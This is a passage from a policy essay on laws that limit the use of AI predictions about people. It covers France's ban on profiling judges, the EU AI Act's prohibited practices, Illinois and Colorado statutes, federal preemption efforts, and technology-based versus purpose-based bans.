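The old laws are good evidence that a legislature can pass a law restricting the use of predictions, and that judges can apply it to tools its drafters never saw, as happened with credit scores. They are weaker evidence that such laws stop the banned use, because there are only a few of them and they differ in many ways. The sample is also skewed toward successes, since a list of laws still in force leaves out failures such as Washington's ban on HIV tests by insurers, which lasted about two years. GINA probably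 passed partly because few employers wanted genetic results, whereas many already buy software that predicts how applicants will perform.

### Laws that already restrict AI inferences

France passed an early law of this kind in March 2019, making it a crime to reuse judges' names to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict how they work. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. In 2016 Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and programmer, had used published court decisions to show that some French judges rejected nearly every appeal against deportation while others accepted many, and the government was preparing to put far more decisions online. The Constitutional Council upheld the rule, accepting that profiles of judges could put pressure on them and help litigants pick a favorable court.

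As of 2011, Paul Ohm had never seen a law that regulated inferences, but this one does. Court decisions stay public, and the offense is drawing inferences from them. The law is a doubtful model because the public has good reason to want to know whether a judge is biased. It also works mainly against people who publish or sell their analysis. A lawyer who privately asks a language model how a judge tends to rule also commits an offense, but nobody else is likely to notice.

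The EU's AI Act bans some practices outright in its Article 5. The law firm Stevens & Bolton lists eight that have been illegal since February 2, 2025. Four of them involve predictions about people:

| Banned practice | What the ban covers | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work and school | Inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice | Written text; pain and fatigue; medical and safety uses |
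| Social scoring | Rating people over time on their behavior or personal traits, if the score leads to harsh treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | A lender's credit score based on relevant financial data |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend from profiling or personality traits alone | Helping officers assess a suspect when objective facts already link that person to a crime |
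| Sensitive traits from biometrics | Sorting people by race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Health and age; the same guesses made from text |

The bans apply to companies that sell or use these systems, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* reports that the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, partly because they carry the act's highest penalties.

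The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the emotion ban, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes. The ban's wording mentions no particular kind of data. The limit to biometric data comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists emotions inferred from written text among the examples the ban does not cover. An employer is therefore barred from using software to identify which workers sound angry in recorded calls, but it may be able to have a language model identify angry workers from transcripts of the same calls.

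An AI lie detector may also escape the ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban covers emotions but seems to omit intentions, although the act's definition of emotion recognition includes both. Other law may fill some of these gaps, because a practice outside Article 5 can still break the EU's data protection law, the GDPR (Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). Hiring software also falls into the act's "high-risk" class, which brings duties such as human oversight. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU has postponed those duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

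Illinois instead regulated the result. Its House Bill 3773, which AI Law Tracker lists as in effect since January 1, 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions from recruitment to dismissal, even if they didn't intend to discriminate. They also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must tell employees that they use AI in these decisions. A worker can file a charge with the state's human rights department and may later sue. The zip code rule covers only one proxy, but the ban on discriminatory effects also covers a model that discriminates through a related measure, such as the length of an applicant's commute.

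An earlier Illinois law, in force since 2020, applies to employers that use AI to analyze video interviews. They must tell applicants beforehand, explain in general how the AI works and get consent. The law sets no penalty for violations.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. The legislature replaced it in May 2026, by votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026)). The new act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

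The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a covered tool by its use. It covers any technology that computes a prediction, score, ranking or recommendation from personal data and "materially influences" a decision about education, a job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The act requires companies to give notice before they use such a tool and to send a plain explanation of its role within 30 days of turning someone down, but it doesn't forbid any predictions.

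Suppose a Denver landlord rejects a tenant because software predicts that she will miss rent payments. She can ask for the data behind the score and correct a wrong income figure, but she cannot demand a correction of the score itself, because the act exempts "opinions, predictions, scores". She can ask a person with authority to reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the landlord ignores her, she cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before he acts. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

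Unless a federal court changes an order from April, the attorney general will not be able to act against companies that break the new law in its first weeks, and perhaps its first months. The judge in xAI's lawsuit approved a joint request to pause enforcement, and the order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. It bars state action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion, and xAI does not have to file that motion until 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

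Business and privacy groups are still arguing over those rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks the state to narrow a presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision, and to give companies a year after the final rules before the duties begin. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which complained about ChoicePoint in 2004, has asked for stronger rules.

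California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They go further in one respect, since a business must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. But *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when a tool substantially replaces human judgment. A company can avoid them if an employee understands the output, considers other information and has the power to decide differently. New York City's hiring law has a similar exception, and outsiders could not tell which employers had used it properly.

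### The federal effort to override the states

The federal government has spent a year trying to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge such laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as pre-empted where it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado had already repealed the law the proposal singled out, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

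Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and EPIC says the same about the FTC. They have a strong case, because overriding state law normally takes an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has given that power. But the administration can still sue. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the administration's intervention on xAI's side as its first court action against a state AI law.

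The Justice Department argued that companies could avoid liability under Colorado's 2024 law only by adjusting their systems by race and sex, which would itself be discrimination. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that no law should make a model "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). This objection has little force against older restrictions on use such as GINA, which bars employers from basing decisions on a genetic test result, however accurate, but doesn't require laboratories to change the result. It is a greater threat to laws based on a model's effects on different groups, such as Illinois's.

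Congress could limit state AI laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Their current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would not affect state rules for the companies and people who use AI, so most of the laws described here would probably remain in force.

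In November Trahan, whose party will hold the House majority from January, proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. The record of the older laws supports her idea. The federal polygraph act and GINA both set only a minimum, so Massachusetts could cover written honesty tests and Illinois could offer fixed damages for questions about family illness. These two states' laws have recently led to far more private lawsuits over such practices than the federal laws. Federal laws that replaced them would have prevented those suits, which would have had benefits as well as drawbacks, since many of the suits concern careless forms.

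### Four proposals and the record

The older rules differ in whether the people affected could see a violation, whether they could sue over it, and how easily others could get around the rules.

| Rule | Could she see the violation? | Could she sue? | Easy way around it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No polygraph tests at work | Yes | Yes | Integrity tests | Routine testing appears to have largely stopped, and questionnaires spread |
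| GINA: no asking about relatives' illnesses | Yes, on the form | Yes | Wellness programs | Workers won cases, though some employers kept asking |
| GINA: no acting on genetic information | Rarely | Yes | Other health data | Workers almost never won |
| Only listed purposes for credit reports | Rarely | Yes | Data sold with a disclaimer | Regulators caught several large breaches |
| South Korea: no revealing fetal sex | Yes, but most who asked wanted to know | No practical reason to | Hints, foreign blood tests | Doctors evaded it openly |
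| New York City: audits of hiring software | No | No | Deciding that the tool falls outside the law | Few employers published an audit |

How easily violations could be seen seems to have mattered more than the right to sue. Workers could sue over both GINA rules, but they succeeded mainly under the one whose violations left a written record. The number of users regulators had to watch also mattered, with three national credit bureaus compared with more than 50,000 registered ultrasound facilities in India. Six rules are too few to separate these causes properly, but they are enough to test the main proposals for AI.

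Many companies want the law to regulate uses of AI rather than models. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy officer, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that Congress should write rules for specific uses instead of "regulating the technology itself". The AI researcher Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thinks the law should regulate each product and not hold the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's new act as a move toward regulating uses.

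The old laws support this position less than they seem to. Congress left the technologies alone, but almost none of the successes came from a rule that only restricted use. The polygraph act forbids the test as well as the use of its results, and the credit law also makes bureaus delete information they cannot verify. GINA's ban on acting on genetic information is the closest to a pure use rule in the table, and it has the weakest record in court.

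Schneier and Hoofnagle also want limits on collecting data, because companies that already hold it can lobby to loosen the rules on its use. The EU has one such limit, a ban on building face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately. According to the law firm Freshfields, the ban does not apply to databases that companies use only to train or test AI without identifying anyone, or to databases from before the ban that nobody has since expanded by such scraping.

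Collection limits work best on data that has an obvious purpose, such as a blood sample. They are much harder to write for AI, because a model can infer a person's age, city or illness from messages about something else. A limit broad enough to stop this would cover most ordinary writing. Collection limits can also discourage things people need. In Miller and Tucker's study, state laws requiring consent before genetic testing were associated with a large drop in cancer risk tests.

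Areheart and Roberts would extend GINA's approach and forbid employers to ask for sensitive information as well as to use it. This approach has the best record because a forbidden question leaves evidence, but an employer with a language model can ask the model instead of the applicant. A legislature could treat the instruction to the model as a forbidden request. An employer that types "which of these applicants are likely to become pregnant?" has asked for the information as clearly as if it had put the question on a form. The applicant would not see that instruction, though, so the rule would need another way to uncover it.

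Others want to regulate developers too. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly to people who ignore the rules. Restrictions on how employers, lenders and insurers use predictions also would not cover some harms, such as a stalker using an AI agent to work out who runs an anonymous account. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought even the June draft in Congress did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

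Legislators have begun to write such laws for fake nude images. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the ban can apply to a general-purpose model if its provider has not taken reasonable safety measures.

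Minnesota's ban on similar "nudify" technology, in force since August, carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, and the Justice Department backed it (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, a judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether the ban violates free speech, and xAI has appealed. The case therefore shows little about how courts will treat laws aimed at tools.

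The older laws offer some precedent for regulating suppliers. The credit law puts most of its duties on the bureaus, and India restricted sales of ultrasound machines, though clinics still sold tests. Unlike an ultrasound manufacturer, an AI developer can make its product refuse certain requests, but no developer can add a refusal to a copy of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. The old laws provide no evidence either way on the harms that most worry Anderljung and colleagues, such as help with building weapons, because they all concern decisions about individual people.

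### What is different about AI

A polygraph examiner sold one kind of prediction, whereas a single language model can estimate an applicant's honesty, health and politics in one reply. Banning the tool would therefore give up far more uses than the polygraph ban did. Governments faced much the same difficulty with ultrasound and restricted one use of the scan, identifying the sex of the fetus. Those bans often failed, but they failed because parents wanted the prediction. Restricting uses still suits a general-purpose tool well in principle.

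In-house use creates a bigger gap, because the credit reporting act does not cover a score that an employer produces itself. The lending law, by contrast, applies to a bank's own formula, and Colorado's act applies to any business that uses a covered tool, including one it built.

The Colorado act is less clear about ordinary chatbots. It exempts them if nobody markets, configures or intends them for important decisions and the provider's use policy forbids using them that way. An employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot probably loses the exemption, because it intends that use. The chatbot's maker keeps its protection, similar to what Spokeo hoped for when it changed its terms.

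The older laws also relied on files. A person who disputes a credit report can read it, and GINA plaintiffs won by using the employer's own questionnaire as evidence. A language model can infer that an applicant has depression and rank her lower as a result, without leaving a separate record of the inference. The usual remedy is to require records. India requires them for scans, and Colorado will require them to be kept for three years after each decision. But records help investigators more than applicants. If Colorado treats the inference about depression as a prediction, the applicant has no right to correct it, even if she finds out about it.

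Purpose is hard to prove, as Mozart Saint Cyr found in his lie detector case against JPMorgan. AI can make this easier, because a manager who rejects a woman over a possible pregnancy can keep the reason in his head, but often has to write it down if he uses a model to do it. Those instructions would be strong evidence if the law made the company keep them and let the applicant obtain them. The law can also shift the burden of proof, as India did by making doctors explain gaps in their records, or stop requiring proof of purpose, as Illinois did. Either approach will also catch some employers who did nothing wrong.

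The hardest problem is that a legislature cannot list every inference a future model might draw. The EU's list of sensitive traits, for example, already omits health. The credit law offers the best solution, which is to list decisions rather than forbidden predictions. That wording covered credit scores and may now cover Eightfold's ratings of job applicants. The Massachusetts lie detector law was also broad enough for a court to let a claim about an online Amazon assessment go forward.

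These examples show that courts can extend a purpose-based duty, such as giving notice or allowing disputes, to a new tool. But nobody has shown what defenders also need, that a purpose-based ban greatly reduced how often companies made an inference they could make cheaply and in private.

### Two ways to write the same ban

Suppose a legislature wants to stop employers from acting on a forecast that a healthy worker will develop heart disease. It could name the technology, as GINA does, and forbid employers to request or use genetic tests and relatives' illnesses. Or it could name the purpose and forbid them to use any information to estimate a worker's risk of future illness when making a decision about a job. Other laws aside, the two drafts would treat the following cases differently:

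| What the employer does | Draft that names the technology | Draft that names the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a polygenic score for heart disease | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Runs a model like Delphi-2M on past diagnoses, weight and smoking | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Asks a chatbot which applicants are likely to become ill | Allowed | Forbidden, if anyone can prove it |
| Buys a general hiring score that happens to mark down signs of poor health | Allowed | Probably allowed |
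| Asks about parents' heart disease and ignores the answers | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Takes DNA swabs to find out who fouled a warehouse | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Screens airline pilots for heart disease | Allowed | Forbidden, unless there is an exception |

The draft that names the technology is easy to apply because a worker only has to show that the employer asked for the test. It also protects people like the two Atlas warehouse workers, whose employer was not predicting anything. But its gaps grow as models like Delphi-2M get better at forecasting disease without DNA.

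The purpose-based draft closes that gap, but it needs exceptions for safety and brings back the problem of proof. It also does little about the general hiring score, because nobody asked for a health forecast. Only a rule about effects, like the one in Illinois, would cover that case, and only if it protected people at risk of illness as a group, which few laws do.

The two drafts work better together. The polygraph act and Australia's new life insurance law combine them, since each names certain technologies and covers others according to their use. For AI, a legislature could forbid employers to request specific sensitive data or to use any method to predict illness, and require them to keep the instructions they give a model. Colorado's act requires records but does not mention those instructions, although the attorney general could still add them to his rules.
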